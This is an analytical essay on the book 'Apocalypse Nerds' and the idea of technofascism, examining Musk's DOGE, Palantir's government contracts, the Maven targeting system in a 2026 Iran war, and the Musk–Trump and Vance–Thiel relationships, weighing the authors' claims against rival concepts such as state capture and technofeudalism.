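# Nastasia Hadjadji on Elon Musk, the Trump administration and tech's capture of the state

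## The authors, their book and what they mean by technofascism

Nastasia Hadjadji is a French journalist who covers the political economy of technology, including who owns it, who pays for it and who profits. In September 2025 she and Olivier Tesquet, an investigative journalist at the magazine Télérama, published *Apocalypse Nerds. Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("how the techno-fascists took power"). They argue that part of the American technology elite and the second Trump administration are dismantling democratic government from within, and they call this technofascism. Other commentators were already using the word in early 2025. Most objections to the term come from people who share Hadjadji and Tesquet's alarm.

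Hadjadji came to the subject through cryptocurrency. Her first book, *No Crypto. Comment Bitcoin a envoûté la planète* (2023), is a critical study of how Bitcoin "bewitched the planet". In *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she discussed Emmanuel Macron's plan to run France like a start-up and the welfare cuts it helped to justify. That plan is a much milder version of the state-as-company idea in her later book with Tesquet, *Apocalypse nerds*. Tesquet has worked for years on surveillance technology, according to OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"*. The book's title refers both to the film *Apocalypse Now* and to an article that Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, published in the Financial Times in January 2025. Hadjadji and Tesquet read "apocalypse" in that article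 in its Greek sense of unveiling.

The book interprets the events of a few weeks in early 2025. On 20 January Donald Trump was sworn in for a second term in front of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Elon Musk. The same day Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office which Musk initially led in practice. Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, adds the deregulation of the digital industry, the choice of the investor David Sacks as "AI and Crypto Czar", and Stargate, a $500 billion computing project led by OpenAI and Oracle. On 11 February Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that regulation must not slow down artificial intelligence. Régnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, recalls that Vance was directly targeting European digital rules. Days later Vance shocked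 his European audience again at the Munich Security Conference.

### Building the definition

Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) give their most concise definition of technofascism in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview with the review La Grande Conversation. They say it combines an authoritarian libertarianism with a fascist-leaning exercise of power. The two parts have separate histories, and the libertarian one is older.

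While working on crypto, Hadjadji found that the Californian computing counterculture, which she traces to the late 1960s, was permissive about drugs and morals but radically hostile to economic regulation. Its members read the novelist Ayn Rand and the Austrian free-market economists, and they thought the market should organise society. For a long time few observers noticed these views. The authors say that Google's closeness to the Obama administration, the Democratic votes of Bay Area employees, and Republican complaints about censorship by "progressive" platforms drew attention away from what the companies' owners believed.

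The next step took place outside California. In the 1980s and 1990s American libertarians were marginal and needed allies. They found them among the paleoconservatives, a current on the right of the Republican Party that favours isolationism, tariffs and traditional values. The alliance produced paleolibertarianism, which combines the free market with a conservative, hierarchical view of society. Unlike ordinary libertarians, paleolibertarians would not leave drugs or prostitution to the individual.

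The authors' chief example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001). They read the book as a plea for a return to monarchical power, which is not quite right, because Hoppe ranks monarchy above democracy but prefers a stateless order of private property to both. They also stress a passage on physically removing people who lead "alternative" lives, including environmentalists, communists and homosexuals, from the community. This passage supports their point better, because it shows how a doctrine of individual freedom can end in expulsions.

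The authors then argue that because paleolibertarianism became the centre of gravity of American libertarianism, and libertarianism was already the dominant politics of the tech elite, paleolibertarianism "almost mechanically" became that elite's centre of gravity too. This is the weakest step in their argument. An executive can call himself a libertarian without having read Hoppe, and the drift of a movement's institutes is weak evidence of what its more casual adherents think. The authors name individuals, Thiel above all, but don't count how many of the tech elite hold paleolibertarian views.

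Curtis Yarvin gives the inference some support. He is a programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007 and founded neoreaction, an online anti-democratic movement also called the Dark Enlightenment after a 2012 essay by the British philosopher Nick Land. Yarvin holds that universities and media form a "Cathedral" that manufactures egalitarian opinion, and that a competent monarch should run the state as a chief executive runs a firm. According to the authors, Hoppe is a guiding figure for Yarvin. Durand Folco reports that Thiel supported and financed Yarvin. The doctrine's influence is less certain. In its review of Arnaud Miranda's book on neoreaction, La Vie des idées (2026) notes that the movement's hoped-for monarchical coup has not happened and that its theory often lacks coherence. Miranda holds that its success lies in shifting the political space of democracies.

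These ideas become technofascism only when combined with executive power. Hoppe's followers at the Mises Institute in Alabama had ideas but no power, and a strongman without the libertarian doctrine would be some other kind of authoritarian. The authors see the two coming together in the Trump administration, which they think borrows more and more openly from the practices and imagery of historical fascism. They say its technofascist wing wants to end redistribution and keep only the state's repressive apparatus, which it would automate and privatise. Their main examples are DOGE and Palantir.

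Elsewhere in the interview, they use the word more loosely, for the way modern technology and its tools "recompose" historical fascism and carry on a counter-revolution against the nation-state and democratic deliberation, which its partisans find too slow. AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025), the announcement of a Geneva event, is looser still and describes a "distributed, opaque form of power". The compact version is the one worth testing, because an observer can check whether each ingredient is present.

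### The quarrel over the word fascism

Henri Verdier, one of the interviewers, told the authors that some people had refused to open the book because "fascism" in the title made them expect a militant tract. The authors begin their defence of the term by arguing that fascism is a process as well as a regime, so it can start again after a regime has ended, when circumstances allow. They think present circumstances are bringing it back in hybrid forms, including technofascism and "carbo-fascism", a politics of unlimited fossil-fuel extraction.

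The authors identify the process by its recurring features, and take the most important from the British historian Roger Griffin. He calls it palingenesis, the rebirth of the national body through purification. The authors see it in Trump's promise to restore America, in the religious right and in transhumanism, which aims to overcome the body's limits through technology. But Griffin's full definition also requires populist ultranationalism. The MAGA base, Trump's nationalist and populist supporters, fits both parts. A billionaire who wants to upload his mind or settle another planet fits only the first, and the authors themselves say that the tech wing wants to make national sovereignty obsolete. Griffin's definition therefore fits the coalition as a whole better than it fits the tech wing. Where the authors emphasise rebirth, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor have since described the same mixture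 as a convergence of apocalyptic fanaticisms in *End Times Fascism*, which Guillaud (2026) reviews in *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps*.

The authors concede that nobody in the Trump administration explicitly identifies with the Nazism or fascism of the twentieth century, and they think it healthy that people argue about the term. But they argue that a set of practices, habits of thought and designated enemies has persisted. They do not see the coalition's disorder as a problem for their argument, and cite Franz Neumann's *Behemoth*, a study of the Third Reich as a field of competing factions, to show that a fascist regime need not be unified.

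The historian Enzo Traverso does not think this is enough. In *Fascism*, Traverso (2025) calls the word "fascism" "clearly inadequate" for Trump, Javier Milei, Giorgia Meloni or Marine Le Pen, and proposes "post-fascism" instead. Most of today's far right claims to accept the framework of liberal democracy and works to destroy it from within. It is conservative, while the interwar movements were utopian, with their New Man and their thousand-year Reich. Traverso regards its view of the state as the most significant difference. Fascism belonged to an age of state expansion, along with the New Deal and the Soviet five-year plans, whereas its successors worship the market.

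Hadjadji and Tesquet already agree with Traverso about destruction from within, which is close to their own thesis. Their argument about utopia is stronger than his. His description suits "Make America Great Again", a slogan about a lost golden age, but not people who plan to abolish death. Hadjadji and Tesquet complain that the dominant utopias today are those of techno-capitalism.

The question of the state is harder for them to answer. They reply that the technofascists keep one side of the thought of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party and whose formula they give as "strong state, sound economy". On this account, technofascists keep the army and the police but get rid of the welfare state. Traverso describes nearly the same thing, as Schmitt corrected by the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, and finds a single precedent for it in Pinochet's Chile, which "was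 not a simple repetition of interwar fascism". Both sides thus describe much the same regime but disagree about its historical origins. The disagreement matters because someone who expects interwar fascism will look for a mass party and a state that takes over the economy, while someone with Chile in mind will look for repression alongside privatisation. The authors' own description is closer to Chile.

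### Is technology only a tool?

Grégory Chatonsky, an artist who works with digital technology, criticises the "techno" half of the word. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, Chatonsky argues that the term implies a fascism that already existed and then used technology to amplify itself. This makes the prefix merely decorative and preserves the comforting belief that technology is neutral and bad people have hijacked it. Chatonsky also worries that the word is becoming too broad to mean anything if it covers both nuclear power stations and TikTok's recommendation algorithm. There is some precedent for this worry, as Régnauld recalls that French critics denounced "electro-fascism" in the 1970s.

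Chatonsky proposes the term "vectofascism" instead. Interwar fascism worked on masses of people gathered in a square before a single image, whereas platforms work on vectors, the strings of numbers that represent users and content inside a computer system. Each user of X sees a different feed, calculated to hold that person's attention, and millions of small reactions can add up to a political force even though the users never meet. The truth also no longer needs to be hidden, because it can be buried in contradictory material that nobody has time to sort.

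Hadjadji and Tesquet can answer part of this. Their looser definition already has technology reshaping fascism, and they do not treat Palantir as a neutral instrument, because a private system that identifies targets for a police force changes who decides and what the force can still do without it. They can also dispute Chatonsky's claim that the Dark Enlightenment "emerges from the very properties of computational vector spaces", since they trace its ideas to Joseph de Maistre and the reaction against the French Revolution, long before computers. Reactionaries who love machines are not new either. Régnauld points to "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's name for the cult of technology at the sources of Nazism, and insists in an interview with Lefèvre (2026), *La technologie n’est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, that technology is not fascist in itself.

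The authors focus on owners, contracts and doctrines, though, and have less to offer on feeds and attention. When Verdier suggested that the problem with AI was its owners and not the technology, the reply was that a handful of companies produce most of it, which is again an argument about ownership. If personalised feeds would also corrode democratic debate under public ownership, Chatonsky has identified a problem that their definition of technofascism misses.

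### Capture, technofeudalism, Muskism

Three other concepts cover much of the same ground, and each would lead an observer to expect different things.

In political science, state capture means that private interests gain control over the state's rules, offices or functions for their own ends. The term became common around 2000, when World Bank economists applied it to firms in post-communist countries that paid officials to write laws in their favour. Someone who sees capture in Washington will expect tailored rules, friendly appointments and large contracts, with benefits that can be traced to particular companies. This view gives no reason to expect attacks on universities or a theory of monarchy. It implies that the captors want a state that still works, because they could gain little from a ruined one.

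The political economist Cédric Durand uses the term "technofeudalism" for a digital economy that relies more on dependence than on production. *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, quotes his argument that Big Tech creates "a dynamic of dependence which ensnares individuals, businesses and institutions alike", partly because it supplies infrastructure that society cannot do without. If Durand is right, dependence should deepen wherever governments rent the same services, whether in Paris or in Washington under either party, even with no ideologue in office. Hadjadji and Tesquet borrow freely from this idea and speak of "structural dependence" on Palantir, so their claim has to be that doctrine adds something to this dependence.

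The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff, who coined "Muskism", more directly contradict Hadjadji and Tesquet, who hold that the aim is to weaken the state until it gives way. Slobodian and Tarnoff told Verfassungsblog (2026) that it would be a mistake to suggest that Musk wants to shrink the state. They say he has sought partnership with it and used its resources since the 1990s, a pattern they call "state symbiosis". Their account implies that Musk will court whichever government has money to spend and will not want the state to collapse. They add that his interest in social media and generative AI is partly a search for institutions that can instil values in the population.

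Technofascism, unlike the other explanations, implies that the coalition should act in ways that bring it no obvious profit: it should keep finding new enemies, attack deliberation as such, and make the state more repressive while cutting its social functions. Few cases clearly support technofascism alone. For example, the authors interpret American support for European nationalists as an assault on liberal democracy, but allow that irritation with EU platform rules may also explain it.

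### The executive who only wants the contract

Suppose the head of a large platform attends the inauguration and praises the president at dinner, hoping for lighter regulation and a share of the defence budget. This executive has never read Yarvin and would do the same for a Democrat. The concept of state capture easily covers this case, but it is awkward for Hadjadji and Tesquet because it meets only half of their definition of technofascism.

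The authors accept that some executives are motivated only by business, and that these may even be the majority. Jean-Louis Missika, their other interviewer, suggested that Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that the rest rallied out of pragmatism and would adapt if fair midterm elections moved power to the Democrats. The authors replied that Steve Bannon and other national conservatives suspect the same. Those conservatives see the loyalty of Bezos and Zuckerberg as a token gesture, but regard Thiel as a thinker of the movement and Sacks as committed for the long term. By this distinction, executives motivated only by business are allies of technofascism rather than technofascists themselves.

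The authors do not always maintain this distinction between believers and opportunists, however. In the same interview they offer a "more Marxist" reading, in which ideology hides business interests and Thiel's talk of the Bible distracts from those of the companies he has invested in. If so, Thiel is also in it for business, and he and Bezos differ only in style. The sociologist Ugo Palheta, who hosted the authors on a podcast, Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, described their subject as at once an ideological constellation, a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism. Opportunists belong to the class fraction but not to the ideological constellation. The authors' best reply would probably be that "technofascist" describes an arrangement of power and not the convictions of everyone in it; plenty of German industrialists did business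 with Hitler without being Nazis. But then the beliefs of Thiel and Yarvin explain less, and the proof must come from what the state does. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, an article in the journal tripleC, makes the more guarded claim that an authoritarian digital capitalism "can turn into" digital fascism.

People who use the word also disagree about the opportunists. Durand Folco argues that the coalition is more than a bargain between cynical elites and a populist, and that it could not exist without a shared political vision. Trench Tech's *Technofascisme*, a podcast recorded with Hadjadji and Tesquet when their book was published, likewise advertised a "coherent project". But in the January 2026 interview, the two say that common enemies hold the coalition together, not shared positive principles, and that its members do not care about doctrinal consistency. This position is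 more plausible, and it allows for executives who only want contracts.

Reviewers disagree about the book's focus on personalities. Rémi Noyon briefly praised it in Le Nouvel Obs in December 2025 as a manual to what the lords of tech have in their heads, frightening and beautiful in the manner of Hieronymus Bosch. The Points d'ancrage blog review *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025) faults the book for this focus. It argues that Musk and Thiel are products of a capitalism that turns language, desire and judgement into units for computation and exchange, and that others are ready to succeed them. Treating them as the main enemy, it argues, lets bankers, insurers and "ethical" tech firms pose as the reasonable alternative while they do the same thing more politely. The authors' emphasis on data centres, energy and defence budgets partly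 answers this criticism, but it is hard to reconcile with a subtitle about how certain people took power. Régnauld, who cites the book for the term "technofascism", similarly worries that a French public focused on Musk and Thiel may conclude that the problem comes from somewhere else, and argues that tech is not a single ideological bloc.

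## Musk, DOGE and the emptying of the state

Hadjadji and Tesquet think the technofascists do not need to overthrow a state, because they can hollow it out. On this account they weaken a liberal democracy from inside until its institutions collapse by themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. The technofascists regard democratic deliberation as inefficient, because it seeks compromise and works through elected representatives.
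2. They would keep the state's coercive arm and get rid of redistribution.
3. Private firms take over the analysis and the decisions behind core state functions such as policing, intelligence and border control.
4. The state loses the ability to do this work alone, and so depends on the firms.

According to the bookshop note published by OpenAgenda, the technofascists tell libertarians who fear the state that algorithms and chatbots can replace it. The book calls the result "souveraineté-as-a-service", a sovereignty without a territory or a people.

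The authors say little about DOGE in their January 2026 interview. They mention Musk mostly as a supporter of European nationalists and as the recipient of a Tesla pay package worth up to a trillion dollars in theory, which they read as a sign that shareholders believe one man holds the key to the future. Palheta linked Musk to DOGE more directly when he introduced the authors on the Spectre podcast. He said Trump had given Musk a ministry to take a chainsaw to what remained of the federal state, except its repressive agencies.

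### What DOGE could and could not do

Only Congress can create a federal department, so Trump created DOGE by using Executive Order 14158 to reorganise the US Digital Service, which, according to Contretemps, the Obama administration had set up to connect the information systems of different parts of government. The order tasked DOGE with modernising federal technology and required agency heads to give its staff access to their unclassified records and computer systems. It set an end date of 4 July 2026. DOGE had no legal power to cancel contracts or dismiss employees, so the agencies had to do both.

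In February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk did not run DOGE and was a presidential adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions. But two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

Musk's team drew its power more from access to computers than from official titles. *The New Fascism Is Here*, an essay from early 2025, describes how the team entered the systems of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, locked out some of its staff and put loyalists in key posts. All 2.2 million federal employees then received an email announcing staff cuts and stricter loyalty criteria and offering "deferred resignation". The essay concludes that the team's target was the administrative infrastructure itself. This fits Hadjadji and Tesquet's account well, because a small group with access to payroll and personnel files can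 do things that would otherwise require the cooperation of thousands of officials.

Staff working for Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, found that DOGE personnel had bypassed cybersecurity rules and copied Social Security and employment data into unverified cloud databases, according to the committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. That source is partisan, but auditors have since found other gaps. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported in August 2026 that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, could find little documentation that DOGE personnel had made financial disclosures or completed ethics training. This lack of documentation matters because, as Harvard's Ash Center pointed out in 2025, Musk could oversee agencies that regulate his companies, including the road-safety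 agency that had repeatedly investigated Tesla's Autopilot. But copying data into an insecure database is not the same as giving it to SpaceX or xAI, and only a handover would show a private firm taking over the state's work.

Judges disagreed about how much of this was legal. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution in the closure of USAID, the foreign aid agency, by using a senior official's powers without a proper appointment. An appeals court suspended his order within days. On 6 June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. On 8 July it allowed the administration to keep planning mass layoffs, without ruling on any particular plan. In September another judge, William Alsup, held that the personnel office had unlawfully directed agencies to fire probationary workers,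 but did not order the government to rehire them. The administration won the disputes with the largest consequences. The July order concerned Trump's authority over the executive branch, and neither Supreme Court order gave Musk any authority of his own.

### Savings, jobs and who lost them

DOGE published its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. It claimed $110 billion from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense counted a further $105 billion in claimed savings from workforce cuts, deregulation and other changes. DOGE stopped updating the page on 1 January 2026.

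The GAO's savings audit, published on 6 August 2026, covers the page's entries up to 7 July. Because DOGE had not explained its methods, the auditors worked backwards from the published numbers, compared them with federal spending databases and examined 31 contracts and 12 grants more closely. MeriTalk reported that DOGE had provided too little information for anyone to verify 96% of the claimed savings. Some of the claims were plainly wrong. According to Fortune (2026), agencies were already ending 108 of the 264 leases that DOGE listed for termination when DOGE was created. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion from a Defense Department IT contract that was never cancelled. Even if the $110 billion were real, it would be about a twentieth of what agencies committed to contracts, grants and leases in fiscal 2025 alone. *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’* (Barrow, 2025) covers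 a friendly interview in which Musk also said he should have worked on his companies instead.

The loss of staff is much easier to establish than the savings, which were mostly unproven. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 327,000 fewer federal jobs in January 2026 than in October 2024, a fall of 10.9%. DOGE does not account for all of it, since a hiring freeze and ordinary retirements contributed, but about 154,000 people had accepted the deferred resignation offer by mid-2025. According to the Senate release, the administration had to reverse many dismissals and cancellations after they caused staff shortages. Losing experienced staff weakens an agency even if it saves no money, so hollowing out is a fair description of what happened to some agencies, above all USAID.

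DOGE's cuts only loosely fit Hadjadji and Tesquet's argument, which implies that they spared the coercive parts of the state and hit redistribution. DOGE's targets included foreign aid and consumer protection, but the Defense Department also lost many civilian employees, and in February 2025 the administration dismissed, then hurriedly recalled, staff who look after nuclear weapons. The tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 is better evidence for the argument. It gave the immigration agency ICE about $75 billion over several years, while the Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce federal spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by roughly $900 billion over a decade. This is very close to the state Hadjadji and Tesquet describe, but Republicans in Congress wrote the law, and Musk publicly attacked it for adding to the deficit.

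Le Grand Continent's *Le DOGE d’Elon Musk a cessé d’exister* (2025) reported in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed, eight months before its term was due to end. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, had told Reuters that it was no longer a "centralized entity". The temporary organisation formally ended on 4 July 2026.

### Yarvin's plan for the civil service

In 2012 Yarvin proposed a programme called RAGE, for "retire all government employees". Open Forum's *The rise of "techno-fascism"* says his plan also had the new rulers ignoring court orders, censoring the press where necessary and ending the funding of universities, scientific institutions and NGOs. It finds that many moves in Trump's first hundred days resemble these steps. According to La Vie des idées, Yarvin wanted officials gone less to save money than because he also counts them as part of the "Cathedral",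 which he thinks must be abolished before a company-state can exist.

The resemblance is partial. About nine in ten federal jobs survived, and the administration mostly appealed court rulings against it, often successfully, rather than ignoring them as Yarvin would have wanted.

A DOGE adviser told the Washington Post in May 2025 that it was an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin. The same article reported that Yarvin scorned what DOGE was doing. Reading an author is weak evidence of carrying out his plan, and the deferred resignation email had a more obvious model in Musk's 2022 ultimatum to Twitter staff, which used the same subject line, "Fork in the Road". Musk could have learned to cut a workforce first and rehire the indispensable people later without neoreaction. Yarvin probably mattered more for making it possible to discuss dismissing a whole civil service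 among people who later had the chance to try a version of it.

DOGE also gives little support to the idea that private firms were taking over the state's decisions. *DOGE Blitzkrieg* (Roberge, Chartier-Edwards and Galaretta, 2026) calls Musk's approach "artificial intelligence statecraft", and DOGE did make some use of AI. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written an AI tool to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation, and that its estimates of what many of them were worth were badly wrong. But the engineer worked for the government, and when he left, no company could charge the department for continued access to his judgement. The authors rely on Palantir for their case that the state is being privatised.

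### Palantir as a theory of the state

Tesquet begins with Palantir's founders, who believed that American intelligence had failed before 11 September 2001 and that a private firm could make up for the failure. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, provided early money. Tesquet then recalls a Reddit exchange in which a user asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, and Thiel replied that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. Tesquet takes the reply as a sign of a deep conviction that the company is a larger entity than the state.

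The exchange took place in September 2014, in a public question session around the launch of Thiel's book *Zero to One*. The English word was "front", as in a front organisation, and Thiel was jokingly reversing a familiar conspiracy theory. The joke may still reflect his attitude, but one line is too little evidence for what Tesquet concludes from it.

His better evidence is ICE's April 2025 contract with Palantir, worth about $30 million, for a system called ImmigrationOS. It is meant to help the agency choose whom to deport first and track departures in near real time. Tesquet says the state is delegating the power to designate targets, identify threats and make operational decisions to an algorithmic infrastructure. The software clearly does some of the work of designating targets and identifying threats. Whether it also makes the decisions depends on how often officers depart from its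 rankings, which neither Palantir nor ICE has made public. The history also complicates the authors' argument, because Palantir was already building ICE's case-management system in 2014, under Obama. His Democratic administration had no technofascist doctrine but had begun to rely on the same supplier, as Cédric Durand's account of digital dependence would predict.

To show what dependence means, Tesquet cites a dispute with the New York police. In his telling, Palantir could tell the police that they were free to end the contract, but that it would take its method of calculation with it and leave them with data they could no longer use. BuzzFeed News reported the dispute in 2017. The police wanted to move to a system they had built with IBM and asked for the analysis their officers had produced with Palantir's software, in a format the new system could read. Palantir resisted, saying this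 would expose its intellectual property. Tesquet is right about the mechanism, since the police owned the raw records but could not easily take away the connections drawn between them over years. He leaves out that the police had a replacement and were leaving anyway. New York is a rich city with a very large police force, so a smaller client might well have stayed. The case shows that leaving is difficult, as it is with a lot of business software, but not that a government cannot leave.

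Tesquet claims that Palantir "is a theory of the state", meaning that its founders see it as a model for a government that is largely automated, technical and free of the friction of debate. He connects this with Carl Schmitt, who held that sovereignty lies in the power to name the enemy, and suggests that designating enemies is what Palantir does all day. The authors also cite the Italian researcher Francesca Bria. Her project *The Authoritarian Stack* traces how companies combine separate sources of information about a population, beginning with security and defence.

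Trump and his officials decided that undocumented migrants were a threat and set the deportation targets. Palantir sells them the means to find people who fit that description. Naming an enemy is different from finding one, so on a strict reading of Schmitt, the sovereign is still in the White House. Tesquet could answer that the software's data and rankings determine what a vague instruction means, and that this is a kind of power even if nobody calls it sovereignty. He would also be right that Palantir no longer presents itself as a mere supplier. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, openly supports Trump's harder line on immigration, and Élucid's *Le manifeste de Palantir* (2026) interprets the company's published manifesto as a political project in which technological urgency justifies doing away with debate. This is good evidence of the company's ambition, but it doesn't show how far that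 ambition has succeeded. The war in Iran offers some grim evidence on that question.

### Maven and the final decision

Maven is a targeting system that Palantir runs for the American military. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets in one day, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed around 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much trust in AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

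Palantir denies that its software was at fault and told Outlook India in September that there was no evidence for the charge. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Amodei's statement about the human and Tesquet's about delegation can both be true, because they concern different stages of the work. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Even with many officers working in parallel, a person approving strikes at that rate has to take most of the supporting analysis on trust, and Amodei's assurance doesn't cover how much time each approval took. His other admission is more useful to the authors, because if the supplier of a model cannot find out what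 it did in a particular strike, outsiders have little chance of assigning responsibility between the officer, the software and an out-of-date map. On present evidence, the case of the school in Minab shows the state's analysis passing to private systems, but it does not show that anyone except the government decided to go to war or to accept such a pace.

### Trump, Musk and who needed whom

Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump within a week. *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026) collects the press reports. Trump said Musk had "lost his mind" and threatened to cancel federal contracts with his companies. Musk called for Trump's impeachment and threatened to take SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft out of service. Tesla lost about $152 billion in market value in a day. Musk does not seem to have captured the government, since he held no office, his money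 did not protect him from the president's anger, and he backed down over Dragon within hours.

A related objection is that DOGE served plans that conservatives had made without Silicon Valley. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) describes the "natcons", national conservatives who organised as a movement from 2019. They want to purge the federal government of disloyal officials so that it can become strong, even authoritarian, like Viktor Orbán's Hungary. Trump had already signed an order making thousands of civil servants easier to dismiss in October 2020, before Musk was an ally. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on presidential power in the conservative programme Project 2025, was already running the White House budget office when Musk left, and he stayed there afterwards. These conservatives want a smaller civil service in order to strengthen the president,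 not to make the state give way, and they deserve more credit than the tech leaders for the parts of DOGE's work that have lasted.

The authors could reply that contracts, data systems and staff outlast Trump's favour. Reuters found in late 2025 that DOGE veterans had moved into senior posts elsewhere. One became chief technology officer of the health department, and another took over the Office of Naval Research. SpaceX is even stronger evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that, after the quarrel, officials reviewed the company's government contracts looking for cuts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. The president was furious with SpaceX and had the legal means to punish it, but he needed it. This shows dependence more clearly than anything in the Palantir story. Yet the state depends on SpaceX because it builds rockets better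 and more cheaply than its rivals. That dependence doesn't require an algorithm that thinks for the state or a wish to see the state collapse. It is closer to the "state symbiosis" that Slobodian and Tarnoff describe.

By the autumn of 2026 Trump and Musk had made up. Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science on 8 October and called him a "national treasure". De Guzman's *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (2026) reports that Musk had put about $366 million into the midterm elections by 13 October, $276 million of it since July. His final total was at least $458 million, but Republicans still lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026).

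Estimates of what Musk received in return vary because they count different things. Cavalli (2026), in *Trump-Musk, la pace si firma a rate*, puts SpaceX's federal contracts since Trump's threat at $6.45 billion. Novaknown reports more than $8 billion for SpaceX's part in Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence project alone. Noah (2026), in *Elon Musk Made Off With $16 Billion of Taxpayer Money*, gives the largest total and calculates a return of 2,200 percent on Musk's political spending. That percentage overstates his gain, since SpaceX has to build and launch things for the money and only part of it is profit. The regulatory favours are harder to explain as ordinary business. Novaknown reports that federal agencies dropped at least eight enforcement cases against Musk's companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that Musk's late disclosure of his Twitter stake cost shareholders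 at least $150 million, but it settled the case for $1.5 million.

This looks much more like state capture than a plan to empty the state. Musk spends heavily on whoever controls the budget, and his companies receive contracts and lenient treatment from a government that can still pay. From January 2027, Democrats will run the congressional committees that approve those contracts and can investigate the dropped cases. They will have few other companies to choose from for launching astronauts and military satellites.

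## Vance, Thiel and the fight over AI rules

Musk's quarrel with Trump does little to weaken Hadjadji and Tesquet's argument, because they never expected the coalition's members to agree. They describe its head as an "aristocracy of techno-capital", company owners who combine libertarian economics with the hope that machines will free them from bodily and earthly limits. Its base is Trump's MAGA electorate, which wants national sovereignty and fewer foreign entanglements. They think the two groups are united by shared enemies, namely democratic institutions, international law, multilateralism and positive law, meaning law that people enact as opposed to a natural order. Trump adds more familiar targets, including immigrants, the radical left, Barack Obama and Greta Thunberg.

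Immigrants are a poor example of a shared enemy, because Trump's allies disagree about skilled immigration. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as an AI adviser, and a public fight followed. Musk defended the H-1B visas that technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, while Steve Bannon wanted to abolish them. Trump sided with Musk at the time, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications.

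Common enemies are not peculiar to fascism either. In *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, the La Vie des idées review of Arnaud Miranda's book, Boussac recalls the "fusionism" that William F. Buckley and Frank Meyer promoted at National Review from the 1950s. They deliberately joined anticommunists, libertarians and religious traditionalists, who disagreed about much, to build an electoral majority. By that standard, Trump's coalition looks like a normal way to organise the American right.

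### Neumann's *Behemoth*

To explain how such a coalition can rule, the authors turn to *Behemoth* (1942) by Franz Neumann, a German Jewish labour lawyer who had fled the Nazis. Neumann argued that four groups ran the Third Reich: the party, the army, the bureaucracy and big industry. Each had its own power to make and enforce rules. They bargained with one another, and Hitler's decisions ratified the bargains. Neumann doubted that this arrangement was a state, and took his title from Thomas Hobbes's book on the English civil war.

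Tesquet takes from Neumann the idea that the regime drew its strength from organising its internal conflicts. He sees the factions around Trump trying to do the same, and borrows Yarvin's phrase about channelling Trump's "monarchical energy". In his view, Trump has no coherent ideology but produces political energy, which the people around him want to extract and put into a lasting form.

The comparison makes the theory hard to disprove, because any quarrel can count as normal for the regime. Neumann thought the Nazi arrangement was brittle. He wrote that only "profits, power, prestige, and above all, fear" held the ruling groups together, and he expected them to break apart once their leader met a worthy opponent. In Washington, unlike in the Germany Neumann described, courts, Congress and voters still settle some of the disputes, so observers can see which faction wins.

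### What Thiel's money bought

The authors call J.D. Vance the interface between the two camps and a political creation of Thiel. In March 2025, Vance told a Washington conference organised by Andreessen Horowitz that he belonged to both tribes, the technology optimists and the populists, and that they did not have to be in conflict.

Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011 and later called the talk the most significant moment of his time there. He then worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel had co-founded. When Vance started his own fund, Narya, Thiel invested in it, as did Marc Andreessen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 Thiel took Vance to Mar-a-Lago to make peace with Trump, whom Vance had attacked in 2016. Thiel also gave $10 million to a political action committee (PAC) backing Vance for the Senate, and his total eventually reached about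 $15 million.

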